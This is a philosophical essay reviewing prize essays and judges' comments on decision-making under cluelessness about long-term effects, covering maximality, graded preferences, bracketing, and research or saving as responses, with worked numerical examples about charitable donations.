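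Without the coin, maximality permits the sure thing, because each bet is worth less than the sure thing on some probability function. But on every function at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more, so the sure thing is never the best option. Tossing the coin to choose between the bets is worth ½ × 10x + ½ × 10(1 − x) = 5, whatever x is. Once the donor can use the coin, maximality itself rules out the sure thing.

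More generally, if the list of options is finite and the credal set contains its limits and all weighted averages of its members, then any option that is best on no function in the set is determinately worse than some random mixture of the others. Nothing can be determinately better than an option that is uniquely best on some function. Thornley therefore proposes choosing an option that is uniquely best on some function and excluding those that are best on none. This rule is close to E-admissibility, and the possibility of mixing gives a reason for it that doesn't depend on disliking permissive rules.

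A donor can often get the same benefit by splitting the money instead of flipping a coin. In the example with family planning, suppose the value of a gift is proportional to its size. Giving 42 percent of the money to the malaria charity and 58 percent to family planning is then worth between 6.3 and 9.6, which is more than the wish charity's 6 on every function. Maximality would therefore forbid giving everything to the wish charity, although it permitted this when the donor had to choose a single charity.

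Finding the options to exclude is harder in practice. Thornley first suggested comparing an action with slight variations on it. Someone deciding whether to give $5 to Make-A-Wish could ask whether further thought would ever make $5 look better than both $4.99 and $5.01. If not, Thornley reasoned, the gift can't be the best option. A commenter pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, so $5 could still be tied for best. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. That leaves the question of whether further thought could ever make the gift look at least as good as every other option, which is much harder to answer.

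It is easier to find an option that is best on at least one reasonable probability function, because people can use the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers. As Thornley notes, this brings clueless people almost back to maximising expected value on a best guess. But their reason for choosing is different. A person with precise credences thinks the chosen action has the highest expected value, while someone following Thornley's rule thinks only that it has the highest expected value on one of many reasonable functions, and may use a different function for the next decision.

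Clifton, one of the judges, called being best on at least one function "a very thin form of support". For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton doesn't want such weak support to override other moral views. Thornley agrees that an action the rule forbids may still be permissible once other moral views are considered.

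Clifton also doubts that someone who prefers neither of two options to a third is required to prefer a mixture of the two to it. Once the coin has landed, the donor does not prefer the selected bet to the sure thing, and so has no reason to follow the coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, likewise concludes that it is hard to justify choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences. Thornley answers that fairness is sometimes a reason to toss a coin. Someone with no preference between helping Amy and helping Bobby may still prefer tossing a coin to simply helping Bobby. The example is good, but it relies on fairness to Amy, and choosing the sure thing over the two bets involves no similar unfairness.

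The coin toss also conflicts with the thought behind Negative Dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) uses a similar structure with pairs of numbers as outcomes. Neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0), but an even chance of each averages (1, 1), which is better than (0, 0). Someone who has already rejected Negative Dominance to prefer Lottery 2 therefore has little reason to object to Thornley's mixture. Splitting a gift avoids Clifton's worry, since the donor never comes to prefer abandoning the plan.

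Another objection is that a better mixture shouldn't count against an option if nobody has identified the mixture. Thornley imagines someone who remembers finding an option determinately better than B but has forgotten what it was. Choosing B still seems wrong. The commenter who raised the objection shared that intuition but wasn't sure whether to trust it, because an option that people can't identify may not really be available to them.

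Even if Thornley's rule is right, it doesn't settle the original choice between the two charities. Each is uniquely best on some function, so the rule permits both.

### Sensitivity to one function, and graded preferences

Lewis objected that a single function can prevent a verdict even if 999 others agree. In the donation case, if d could be anything from 0.37 to 0.8, the malaria charity would be worth between −60 and 4.5, and the wish charity, worth 6, would be determinately better. Adding one function on which d is 0.35 changes this, because the malaria charity is worth 7.5 on that function. Maximality then permits choosing either charity, even though the malaria charity is ahead by only 1.5 units on one function and behind by up to 66 on the others.

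Magnus Vinding builds on this objection in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. In one of his examples, a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. Doing nothing is certain to prevent none of the torture, while the intervention's expected effect ranges from preventing all of it to adding a nanosecond. Maximality permits doing nothing, however many beings are involved. A tiny piece of evidence that removed the extra nanosecond could then make the intervention mandatory. And if the ends of the range are vague, there may be no fact about whether a person is required to intervene.

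One commenter replied that calling a probability function an outlier assumes it is less credible than the rest. If the credal set contains only equally defensible functions, the number of functions favouring each option carries no information. This is a fair defence of maximality for an ideal credal set. Vinding responds that people who can tell plausible functions from implausible ones can probably make finer distinctions too, and that including the functions at the edge is the most arbitrary choice.

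Vinding's alternative is to let preferences come in degrees. If A is determinately better than B, the degree of preference for A is 1. If neither is determinately better, the degree is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range).

In the donation case, the wish charity has a midpoint of 6 and a half-width of 0, while the malaria charity has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5. The degree of preference for the wish charity is therefore (6 + 22.5) ÷ 37.5 = 0.76. In the version where one function is added to a range of 0.37 to 0.8, the degree falls from 1 to about 0.96, rather than from a firm preference to none. Vinding offers the formula as a simple illustration and thinks there may be better ones.

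Mogensen, as a judge, agreed that the objections to maximality deserve serious attention, but wasn't sure what a graded preference means. Maximality is a rule for whether a person should prefer A to B, which seems to call for a yes or a no. A degree of 0.76 could mean that the donor should give 76 percent of the money to the wish charity, that the case for it is fairly strong, or that its midpoint is higher. Vinding suggests the degree could guide how much people stake on an option and how hard they look for more information.

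Clifton raised a more technical problem, which is that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the preference. Vinding supplied an example with four functions:

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
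| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A is preferred to degree 0.5 without the background Z, and B to degree 0.5 with it. Vinding suggests this could be reasonable if the range of total expected value is what matters. But Z might be events in a distant galaxy that will happen whatever anyone does, and it is hard to see why they should affect which charity to support.

Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the differences between two options, which the background can't change. This gives the same answer as minimax regret when there are only two options, but with three, the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the options are worth (0, 0, 0), (−2, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 2) on three functions. The first beats the second because it is ahead by as much as 2 and behind by at most 1. For the same reason, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Clifton isn't sure that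 graded preferences have to avoid such cycles, but a cycle makes it hard to choose from all three options.

DiGiovanni worries that the degrees may be too vague to use. If the lower limit for d could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and the upper limit anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, the degree of preference for the wish charity could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.76. A positive degree favours the wish charity and a negative one favours the malaria charity, so the donor is clueless again. Vinding replies that a graded rule will usually leave fewer comparisons unresolved than maximality does, and that some strategies have much better arguments for them than against them. That may be true when the ends of the range are only slightly vague. But to apply the formula to choices that depend on the far future, the donor must know whether the best reasonable estimate is further above zero than the worst is below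 it, which is close to what the donor couldn't judge in the first place.

The other essay that tied for second defends a form of bracketing, which would leave the effects on future generations out of the comparison if the donor can't tell which charity is better for them.

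## Leaving out the effects one cannot compare

Most people would say the donor should clearly choose the malaria charity over the other one, because it saves a child's life and nobody can tell how it affects later centuries. Maximality doesn't support this reasoning, because the unknown effects stay in the total and make it indeterminate. Kollin and colleagues have developed the reasoning into a decision theory called bracketing, which bases a choice on the effects people can compare and leaves out those they can't.

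Someone who uses bracketing admits that the comparison of total value is indeterminate, but denies that this makes both options permissible. Bracketing differs from giving later benefits less weight. If an action's effects next year were harder to compare than its effects in a century, bracketing would leave out next year's effects.

### The two procedures

Kollin and colleagues divide an action's consequences among beneficiaries, which may be people or regions of space and time. In bottom-up bracketing, one compares options A and B for each beneficiary separately. If expected welfare for a beneficiary is higher under A on some probability functions in the credal set and higher under B on others, one leaves that beneficiary out. One then adds up the expected welfare of the remaining beneficiaries and follows the result if it is determinate.

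In top-down bracketing, one looks for groups of beneficiaries whose combined welfare gives a determinate comparison between options A and B. Only the maximal groups count, those that no further beneficiary could join without making the comparison indeterminate. If at least one maximal group favours A and none favours B, one should choose A. If some favour A and others favour B, there is no verdict and either option is permissible.

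In the donation case, the beneficiaries are the child at risk of malaria, the sick child who might get a wish, and future generations. Kollin and colleagues intend both procedures to leave out future generations, which would put the malaria charity ahead by 10 − 1 = 9 units. But their figures don't quite produce this result. They put the probability that resources run out at 0.3 after a gift to the wish charity and at 0.3 to 0.8 after a gift to the malaria charity. The table shows the malaria charity's advantage with that range and with a slightly wider one.

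| Beneficiary | Range of 0.3 to 0.8 | Range of 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 10 |
| Sick child | −1 | −1 |
| Future generations | −75 to 0 | −75 to 15 |
| All three | −66 to 9 | −66 to 24 |

With the original range, the malaria charity is never better for future generations and is usually worse. By the paper's standard, that makes the wish charity determinately better for them, so future generations are not left out. Bottom-up bracketing gives no verdict, because the total runs from −66 to 9. Top-down bracketing also gives no verdict, because the malaria charity is better for the two children taken together, while the wish charity is better for the sick child and future generations taken together. With the wider range, future generations could gain or lose, so they are left out, and both procedures recommend the malaria charity.

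Bracketing removes an effect on a beneficiary only if the effect could be either a benefit or a harm. An effect that might harm the beneficiary but could not benefit them still counts, however imprecise its size.

### An option that is worse in every state

The two procedures can give different results. In the next example, the probability of some claim X could be anything from 0 to 1, and the choice does not affect whether X is true.

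| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 (total 11) | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 (total 11) |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 (total 20) | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 (total 20) |

Option A is better for Ben if the probability of X is above 2/3 and better for Cal if it is below 1/3, so bottom-up bracketing leaves both of them out. Only Ann remains, and she is 1 unit better off with A. Bottom-up bracketing therefore recommends A, even though option B produces more total welfare whether or not X is true.

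Top-down bracketing recommends B, because B is ahead by 9 for the three people together on every probability function. When the comparison for everyone is determinate, everyone together is the only maximal group, so it never overturns a determinate comparison. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

They also considered using the bottom-up procedure only when the total is indeterminate. But suppose a fourth person, Dee, might gain or lose so much that the total becomes indeterminate. The modified rule would then leave out the effects on Ben, Cal and Dee and choose A, even though B is still clearly better for Ben and Cal as a pair.

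Top-down bracketing can also, oddly, favour one option for each part of a group and a different option for the whole group. Suppose Ann has a twin with exactly the same prospects. The method favours A when applied to Ann and Ben alone, and also when applied to Cal and the twin alone, but it favours B when applied to all four. Kollin and colleagues reply that under B it is certain that either Ben or Cal will get 20 units, which one can see only by considering them together. This is a good explanation, but it means people can't always settle a large decision one part at a time.

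### A defence of the bottom-up procedure

In an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a writer using the name Impartial Partially argued that the effect on Ann should settle the choice after all. Ann could object to B because it makes her worse off on every function. Ben and Cal have no such objection to either option, given what the person choosing believes. If altruism is concern for each individual, one should compare each person's prospects before adding anything up.

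The essay supports this with an infinite row of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, although everyone is better off. This is a good reason to keep track of who gets what, but a weaker reason to think B is the wrong choice for Ann, Ben and Cal, because with only three people the totals do reflect the difference.

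In the judges' comments on the essay, published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen praised its clarity and rigour but doubted that the principle behind it supports A. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 units under B. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who loses 20 units, while Ann gains 1 and whichever of Ben and Cal isn't Twiggy gains 10. Under this description, nobody is left out of the comparison, and B is better by 9 units.

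When we know who the people are, it seems right to reply that "Twiggy" is only a label and that the real people are Ben and Cal. But we know people of the distant future only by descriptions, such as "whoever lives here in 2500", so a procedure that depends on the choice of description is hard to apply to them.

DiGiovanni found bottom-up bracketing more plausible after reading the essay, but thought that moments of people's lives would make better basic units than whole lives. DiGiovanni also doubted that the best-motivated forms of bracketing would give much guidance.

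### Whether indeterminate effects still carry weight

The bottom-up procedure rests on a principle called Super-Strong Pareto. Under the more familiar Strong Pareto principle, an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Super-Strong Pareto requires only that it be better for someone and not worse for anyone. Their implications can differ only when an option is neither better, worse nor equally good for someone, as with Ben and Cal.

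The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that Super-Strong Pareto rests on a mistake about how reasons combine. If two options are equally good for Ben, the reasons on each side cancel out, and a small benefit to Ann can decide between the options. If they are incomparable for Ben, the reasons don't cancel out, so Ann's benefit need not settle the matter. His argument also threatens top-down bracketing, under which the effects on the two children settle the donation case as if the effects on future generations cancelled out.

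Kollin and colleagues answer that Hedden assumes the view of reasons they reject. On their view, someone for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason either way. This reply shows that Hedden's argument isn't decisive, but their own view still rests mainly on the intuition that the donor should save the child.

The view is also a problem for people who want to be impartial, because whether a benefit affects the choice can depend on who receives it. Suppose two gifts differ only in their effects on future generations, and the difference could be anything from −75 to 15 units. Adding 1 unit for future generations to either gift would leave the comparison indeterminate. But if that unit went to a child alive today, the donor would have to choose the gift that included it under both procedures.

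The intuition is less clear in other cases. In one, a sniper can't tell whether her bullet would hit a terrorist or a nearby child, but knows that the recoil will hurt her shoulder. If we treat everything the bullet might do as one effect and leave it out, the pain in her shoulder becomes the reason not to fire. One participant in an online discussion of the case found this appealing at first, but on reflection saw no better reason to leave out both the child and the terrorist than to leave out just one.

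DiGiovanni, a co-author of the theory, has also wondered whether a verdict from bracketing is as morally urgent as one reached because the other effects cancel out. The prize essay replies that effects that cancel in expectation may still turn out to be enormous. If a rescue is also equally likely to greatly help or greatly harm future people, we don't feel that saving the person matters any less. The comparison is fair, though the probabilities justify setting the long-term effects aside only in the rescue case, not in the donor's.

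### Cycles and planning ahead

Both procedures can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. In this example, the probability of X could again be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Ben, if X is true | Ben, if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The cycle arises because Ben drops out of some comparisons but not others.

| Comparison | Difference for Ann | Difference for Ben | Difference for both | Winner |
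|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 | B |
| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | C |

Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can rank options by which one a person should choose, without claiming that the chosen option is better. If all three options are available at once, they suggest ruling out an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. None of the three meets that condition, so all are permissible. A slightly worse version of A would be ruled out, because A beats both it and everything it beats.

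A series of choices is more dangerous. Suppose you have A, and someone offers to exchange it for A−, which is slightly worse for both Ann and Ben. If you refuse, you can exchange A for B, and if you refuse that too, you can exchange A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series.

You can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last offer, where you would take C because C beats A. Refusing the offer before it would therefore leave you with C, so you would accept B, which beats C. At the first offer, you are then choosing between A− and B. You choose A− because it is still better for Ann, and Ben is left out of the comparison. You have exchanged A for something worse for everyone, although you could have kept A by refusing every offer.

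Kollin and colleagues avoid this by adapting the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's "wise choice" approach. Before bracketing, you discard any plan that at some point requires an option with determinately lower total expected value than another plan you could realistically carry out. This removes the plans that end with A or A−, because C is determinately better than both. You then use bracketing to compare the remaining plans, which end with B or C. You leave Ben out, and Ann prefers B, so you refuse A− and take B.

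It is indeterminate whether B is better or worse in total than the A you started with, so you haven't accepted a certain loss. But you have turned down A− for B, even though bracketing ranks A− above B when they are the only two options. The authors accept this because they think determinate differences in total value should take priority. They are less confident about decisions in which people can gather information first. New information might make the effects on Ben comparable, but the rule won't always recommend looking for it, even when looking seems sensible.

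### What happens to far-future harms

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes. People can usually tell what a malaria net does for the child who sleeps under it, but they usually can't tell what any gift does for those who live a thousand years later, so bracketing leaves those later beings out of the comparison.

Bracketing does not let someone ignore the far future's goods while still counting its harms, because it removes a beneficiary's happiness and suffering together. Leaving out only the happiness requires a suffering-focused view, and someone with that view still has to know whether an action increases or reduces far-future suffering. If that is indeterminate, bracketing removes the suffering too.

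Suppose a donor who counts only suffering can fund either safeguards against permanent malevolent rule or pain relief that prevents 2 units of suffering among patients alive today. For simplicity, we can treat the far future as a single beneficiary.

| Far-future suffering that the safeguards prevent | Total advantage of the safeguards | Verdict under either procedure |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 5 | −3 to 3 | pain relief |
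| 0.05 to 5 | −1.95 to 3 | either is permissible |
| 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | safeguards |

In the top row, the safeguards could backfire, so the far-future effects are left out and the effects on the patients determine the choice. In the middle row, the safeguards determinately reduce far-future suffering, but perhaps by less than the pain relief reduces suffering now. The effects on the patients then favor the pain relief, the far-future effects favor the safeguards, and neither are left out. In the bottom row, the safeguards prevent more suffering than the pain relief on every function, so no effects are left out.

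Work to reduce s-risks therefore remains permissible if, counting its side effects, it determinately reduces far-future suffering. For bracketing to require this work, it must usually also prevent more suffering than the near-term alternative on every function. A donor can't improve the case for safeguards by leaving out their unwelcome side effects. If the safeguards might cause a war between rivals that would affect the same beings as the malevolent regime, the donor has to count both risks together.

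Bracketing doesn't exclude AI safety work either, since an AI takeover might happen soon enough to kill people alive today. DiGiovanni answers that one would still have to show that a particular project makes takeover less likely, and that money spent on it does more good for the people and animals who stay in the comparison than money spent on the best alternatives, such as improving animal welfare. Even a successful argument of this kind would be about preventing deaths in the near future, so it could favour different projects from an argument about preventing suffering over the next million years.

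Counting only suffering can make bracketing less decisive. Clifton considers a campaign to persuade people to eat fewer animal products. It would spare farmed animals, but less farmland might mean more wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose the campaign prevents 10 units of suffering among farmed animals and adds between 0 and 30 among wild ones. For someone who counts only suffering, the campaign is determinately good for the farmed animals and determinately bad for the wild ones, so neither group is set aside and the total remains indeterminate. Someone who also counts happiness might value the extra wild lives at anything from −30 to 30. Bracketing would then set aside the wild animals and recommend the campaign because it helps the farmed ones.

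### People, places and moments

Treating the far future as one beneficiary makes it easy to leave out. If each future person is a separate beneficiary, many of them may remain in the comparison, because almost any action changes who will be born.

Suppose Rosa can be born only if the donor gives to the malaria charity, and Sam only if the donor gives to the wish charity. Each would have a life worth 50 units. The probability that each is born after the relevant gift could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, whatever the probability for the other. If never existing counts as 0, the malaria charity is better for Rosa by 5 to 20 units and the wish charity is better for Sam by 5 to 20, so neither effect is left out. The effects on the saved child and the sick child still favour the malaria charity by 9 units in total, but adding the effects on Rosa and Sam makes its advantage anything from −6 to 24.

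Top-down bracketing doesn't help, because the two children and Rosa form a maximal group that favours the malaria charity, while the sick child and Sam form one that favours the wish charity. A real gift could affect the identities of billions of future people, with enormous numbers on each side. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni's worry that a malaria donation seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, with no way to tell which effect is larger.

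Comparing regions of space and time avoids this problem. If Rosa and Sam would live in the same valley at the same time, the valley could contain anywhere from 15 fewer to 15 more units of expected welfare after a gift to the malaria charity. The valley then drops out, and the comparison depends on the two children. But a valley matters morally only because of those who live in it. The regions also have to be small. If the whole planet over all of history were one region, the two children would drop out along with everyone else.

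Clifton calls this a trade-off, since regions give the intuitive answer but people are the units that matter morally. One possible compromise is to pair people who play similar roles in the two possible futures, such as Rosa and Sam, and treat each pair as one beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind by Christopher Meacham. It would make it possible to leave out many future people, but someone has to decide which people to pair, and different pairings could give different verdicts.

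Even when people's identities are fixed, it matters whether one considers whole lives or parts of them. A commenter described an act that provides a tasty snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will very probably cut someone in a hundred years. The act also changes the risk of a long dictatorship, in an unknown direction. The injured person might live under that dictatorship or escape it, so the act's effect on their whole life could be indeterminate. That person would then be left out of the comparison, and the act would be favored because of the snack, which seems wrong.

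Looking at moments of people's lives might keep the injury in the comparison, but small changes can alter who exists at a given moment, and in what state, at least as easily as they alter who is born. Some moments of terrible suffering will happen only if the donor gives to the malaria charity, and others only if the donor doesn't, so the verdicts may conflict again.

According to the prize essay, there will sometimes be no verdict, and this is not a fault. If one act saves someone from malaria but might also bring someone into a life of misery, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1, perhaps either choice is permissible. This position is consistent, but if most donations create conflicts like this among future people, person-based bracketing will rarely resolve the cases that motivated it.

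### Bracketing whole moral views

Kollin and colleagues suggest that their ideas could also apply to people who are uncertain which moral theory is correct. *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* illustrates the appeal of this with someone who has 95 percent credence in a consequentialism that counts all effects and 5 percent in one that counts only effects people can realistically assess. The first view makes no recommendation, so the second can determine what the person should do, however little credence they give it.

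DiGiovanni objected that the restriction may be arbitrary. A gift to promote humane slaughter could help farmed animals soon, but by changing meat prices it might increase the suffering of wild animals later. Whether the gift looks good under the restriction would then depend on how far ahead one counts effects.

DiGiovanni's metanormative bracketing treats whole moral views much as top-down bracketing treats beneficiaries. DiGiovanni's example is kicking a puppy, which might outrage a bystander into working harder on AI safety, with unknown effects on the far future. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to impartial consequentialism, which puts the value of the kick anywhere between −100 and 100, and a weight of 0.1 to following their conscience, which puts it at −10. The weighted average runs from −91 to 89, so the uncertainty in one view makes the comparison indeterminate. Metanormative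 bracketing leaves out the consequentialist view, so the person should follow their conscience and not kick the puppy.

DiGiovanni argues that moral views are the natural units here, because people who are unsure about morality are trying to combine the verdicts of different views. But it isn't always clear what counts as one view. Kuutti Lappalainen proposed the case of Elena, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product. She can leak it to the press, which would have the best consequences, or report it internally, which would be more loyal. If she thinks she is torn between one form of consequentialism and one form of virtue ethics, metanormative bracketing permits both actions. If she splits each into two more specific views, it may end up permitting only one action, even though her moral beliefs are the same.

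DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours near-term causes, since it lets people who would otherwise be clueless follow ordinary bracketing. But people may give some weight to a view with precise credences, on which the stakes of long-term work would be enormous. For example, 1 percent weight on a view that values a long-term project at a million units contributes 10,000 units, while 10 percent weight on a view that values a near-term project at 100 units contributes only 10.

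DiGiovanni replies that values from such different views aren't on the same scale, and that the reasons for using precise credences about the far future are too weak to justify such large stakes. Someone could object that the 1 percent weight already reflects the weakness of those reasons. DiGiovanni grants that it isn't obviously unreasonable to favour long-term work here.

The answer may also depend on how much time the long-term work would take from near-term causes. A career in a long-term cause takes decades that could have gone to helping people or animals in the near term, and DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing at least permits the near-term career. But suppose a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs strategic advice. Giving it takes little time from near-term causes, so DiGiovanni thinks one should give the advice that is best according to one's long-term views.

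## Research, saving, wagers and other moral reasons as responses

A donor who can't tell which of two charities is better could instead pay for research, or keep the money until somebody knows more.

### Research and saving

In the donation case, a gift to the wish charity is worth 6 units. A gift to the malaria charity is worth 15 if the probability that resources run out stays at 0.3, and −60 if it rises to 0.8. Suppose a study could establish which of these two figures is right, and let q be the donor's credence that it is 0.3. A donor who waits for the study can then pick the better charity, which has an expected value of

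15q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 9q.

Giving now is worth 6 if the donor chooses the wish charity and 15q − 60(1 − q) = 75q − 60 if the donor chooses the malaria charity. If q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the donor can't compare the two gifts, because the malaria charity is better only when q is above 0.88. But waiting for the study beats the wish gift by 9q, which is at least 0.9 units, and beats the malaria gift by 66(1 − q), which is at least 6.6 units. Paying 0.5 units for the study is therefore determinately better than giving to either charity now.

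Few studies are this conclusive. If the study narrowed the range only from 0.3–0.8 to 0.3–0.5, a malaria gift would be worth between −15 and 15 units. The donor would have paid for the research and still have no verdict on whether to give.

Research also has side effects. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, point out that gathering evidence is itself an action, and that people are as clueless about its effects as about those of most other actions. In the example, the study's smallest advantage over the wish gift is 0.4 units after subtracting its cost. If side effects could add or remove 1 unit, the advantage would range from −0.6 to 8.6, and the donor would be clueless again.

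DiGiovanni raises this objection even against discreet preparations for the future, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. Someone who saves money for a better opportunity might inspire others to do the same, leaving an urgent project without funds. Someone who spends their free time studying whether a project is robust might then attempt something worse than they would have otherwise. The benefits of research do grow with the stakes, since multiplying every value in the example by a million would also multiply the study's advantage by a million. But however trivial the side effects sound, the donor still has to be confident that the benefits outweigh them on every probability function, and both may depend on events centuries away.

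More conspicuous preparations, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, can go wrong in more ways. People who want their values to have more power in future need access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe, but gaining one can make them lose another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make a misaligned AI takeover more likely.

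In the discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding argues that not knowing which considerations we have missed is a reason to build up resources, because they will let people act on those considerations once someone discovers them. DiGiovanni answers that this benefit may be smaller than the unintended effects on lock-in. Vinding accepts that those effects may be large, but thinks they only weaken the case for saving and research. The weakened case could still be enough under Vinding's graded rule if the arguments in favour are stronger than those against, but it isn't enough under maximality if saving has lower expected value than an alternative under even one reasonable probability function.

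A forum post on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* describes a further problem with saving. Savings increase the power of whoever spends them, whether the donor in 20 years or somebody's descendants in 200. If those people choose badly, the extra money makes their mistake bigger, so it matters whether they will be less clueless than we are. DiGiovanni guesses in *AMA* that people are slowly becoming less clueless, because rapid AI progress makes it easier to reason about what will shape the far future. But better forecasts of the next few years wouldn't be enough, and even very advanced AI might not help if the answer depends on parts of reality that nobody can observe. A lock-in could also happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

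*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that the difficulty of a question is a reason to investigate further, and that it is premature to conclude that no investigation could ever lead to a reasonable judgement. DiGiovanni could agree, having accepted that enough information and good enough models would in principle end cluelessness. DiGiovanni also suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered overlooked considerations at different rates, to see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more frequent. This would at least provide evidence about a matter that both sides now settle by intuition.

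### Simple rules and broad improvements

Thorstad and Mogensen consider everyday choices, such as whether to sleep in. Getting up early might make someone more productive, and the extra work has a tiny chance of influencing people for centuries. If such effects dominate expected value, it is unclear which option is rational, and modelling them properly would take years, far longer than the person has to decide. Precise probabilities don't help much, because the answer could depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of averting a catastrophe while sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, and people can't reliably tell such numbers apart. Treating very small probabilities as zero leads to the same difficulty, since nobody knows exactly where the cut-off should be or which side of it these chances fall on.

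Their solution is to judge how people decide rather than which option they choose. A person with limited time can rationally follow a heuristic, a simple rule that leaves out most long-term effects, if it produces effective decisions without too much effort. This is a good answer to the worry that longtermism makes even setting an alarm clock exhausting, but it is less helpful to a donor who needs a reason to think that following the rule leads to better total consequences, as DiGiovanni's normative premise requires.

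One possible reason comes from statistics, where simple methods often beat complicated ones because noise in the data misleads them less. Apart from noise that no method can remove, the average squared error of an estimate is

error = bias² + variance.

A method's bias is how far off it is on average, and its variance is how much its answers change from one sample of data to another. Its mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A detailed model with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9, while a simple rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5. But if the rule's bias is 4, its error is 17.

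Statisticians can compare two methods by testing them on held-back data. Nobody has such data on the total effects of actions over thousands of years, so nobody knows how biased a rule like "prevent disasters" is. In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni goes further, calling the trade-off irrelevant when the problem is that the whole model may be wrong. DiGiovanni also doubts that people can tell in advance which ways of deciding work well over the long term.

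History might offer some guidance. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 trying to do as much good as possible. This person couldn't have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed correctly that promoting peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions was important. Perhaps these broad improvements are still among the best things to work on. Holden Karnofsky similarly observes that following common-sense morality often turns out unexpectedly well.

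DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Peace and reflection helped people over the next two centuries because human welfare still depended on familiar economic and biological causes, but the welfare of all sentient beings across space may depend on very different ones. The record already looks worse if it includes animals, since the stability that benefited people also made factory farming possible. Success also depends on the goal, and someone in 1800 who wanted above all to save souls might regard the effects of modern philosophy as a disaster. Weak evidence can't decide between much larger considerations that nobody knows how to weigh, for the same reason that a small bonus can't settle an indeterminate comparison.

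Paul Christiano gives a different reason to trust simple arguments: they have fewer steps that could be wrong. If each step has a 50 percent chance of being right, a one-step argument is right half the time and a five-step argument about 3 percent of the time. But an action may have many more indirect effects than direct ones. Suppose it has one direct effect and a thousand indirect effects that each take five steps, and each effect is worth 1 unit if it happens. The direct effect contributes 0.5 units in expectation, while the indirect effects would contribute about 31 if they all pointed the same way. Ignoring the indirect effects requires a reason to think that they roughly cancel out or that there aren't many of them, and DiGiovanni thinks we have no reason to believe either.

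### Acting as if one were not clueless

Many people respond to cluelessness by carrying on as before. In an online discussion of DiGiovanni's argument, one participant defended this as a wager. If people aren't clueless, some action has the best expected consequences, and if they are, no other action is better than that one. So whatever credence they give to cluelessness, they should do what they would have done anyway.

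A wager on not being clueless would work if being clueless meant that every option had the same expected value. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that they are clueless, and the project they favour is worth 10 units if they aren't. If the project is worth 0 when they are clueless, its overall value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and they should go ahead. But if its value when they are clueless could be anything from −100 to 100, its overall value is indeterminate, anywhere from −67 to 73.

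The participant who proposed the wager could reply that a view which makes no recommendation shouldn't affect the decision. But something is still at stake if people are clueless, because other moral reasons remain. Suppose a fundraiser could raise more money for a long-term project by exaggerating the evidence for it. If the project has the best expected consequences, the fundraiser might think this justified. If they are clueless about the consequences, the extra money doesn't justify exaggerating, and honesty is still a reason not to. The fundraiser has to weigh these conflicting recommendations, and the wager provides no way to do this. The participant doubted, however, that other moral theories escape cluelessness any better than consequentialism does.

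It is also unclear what "carrying on as before" means. DiGiovanni points out that people who reject the argument for cluelessness should act differently depending on where they think it goes wrong. Those who think they may ignore effects they can't compare should probably favour near-term causes. Those who think people must always make a best guess should consider as many far-fetched possibilities as they can. Those who think being cautious avoids the problem should save. DiGiovanni adds that people who admit they work on AI risk only because nobody has suggested anything better will be more open to better ideas.

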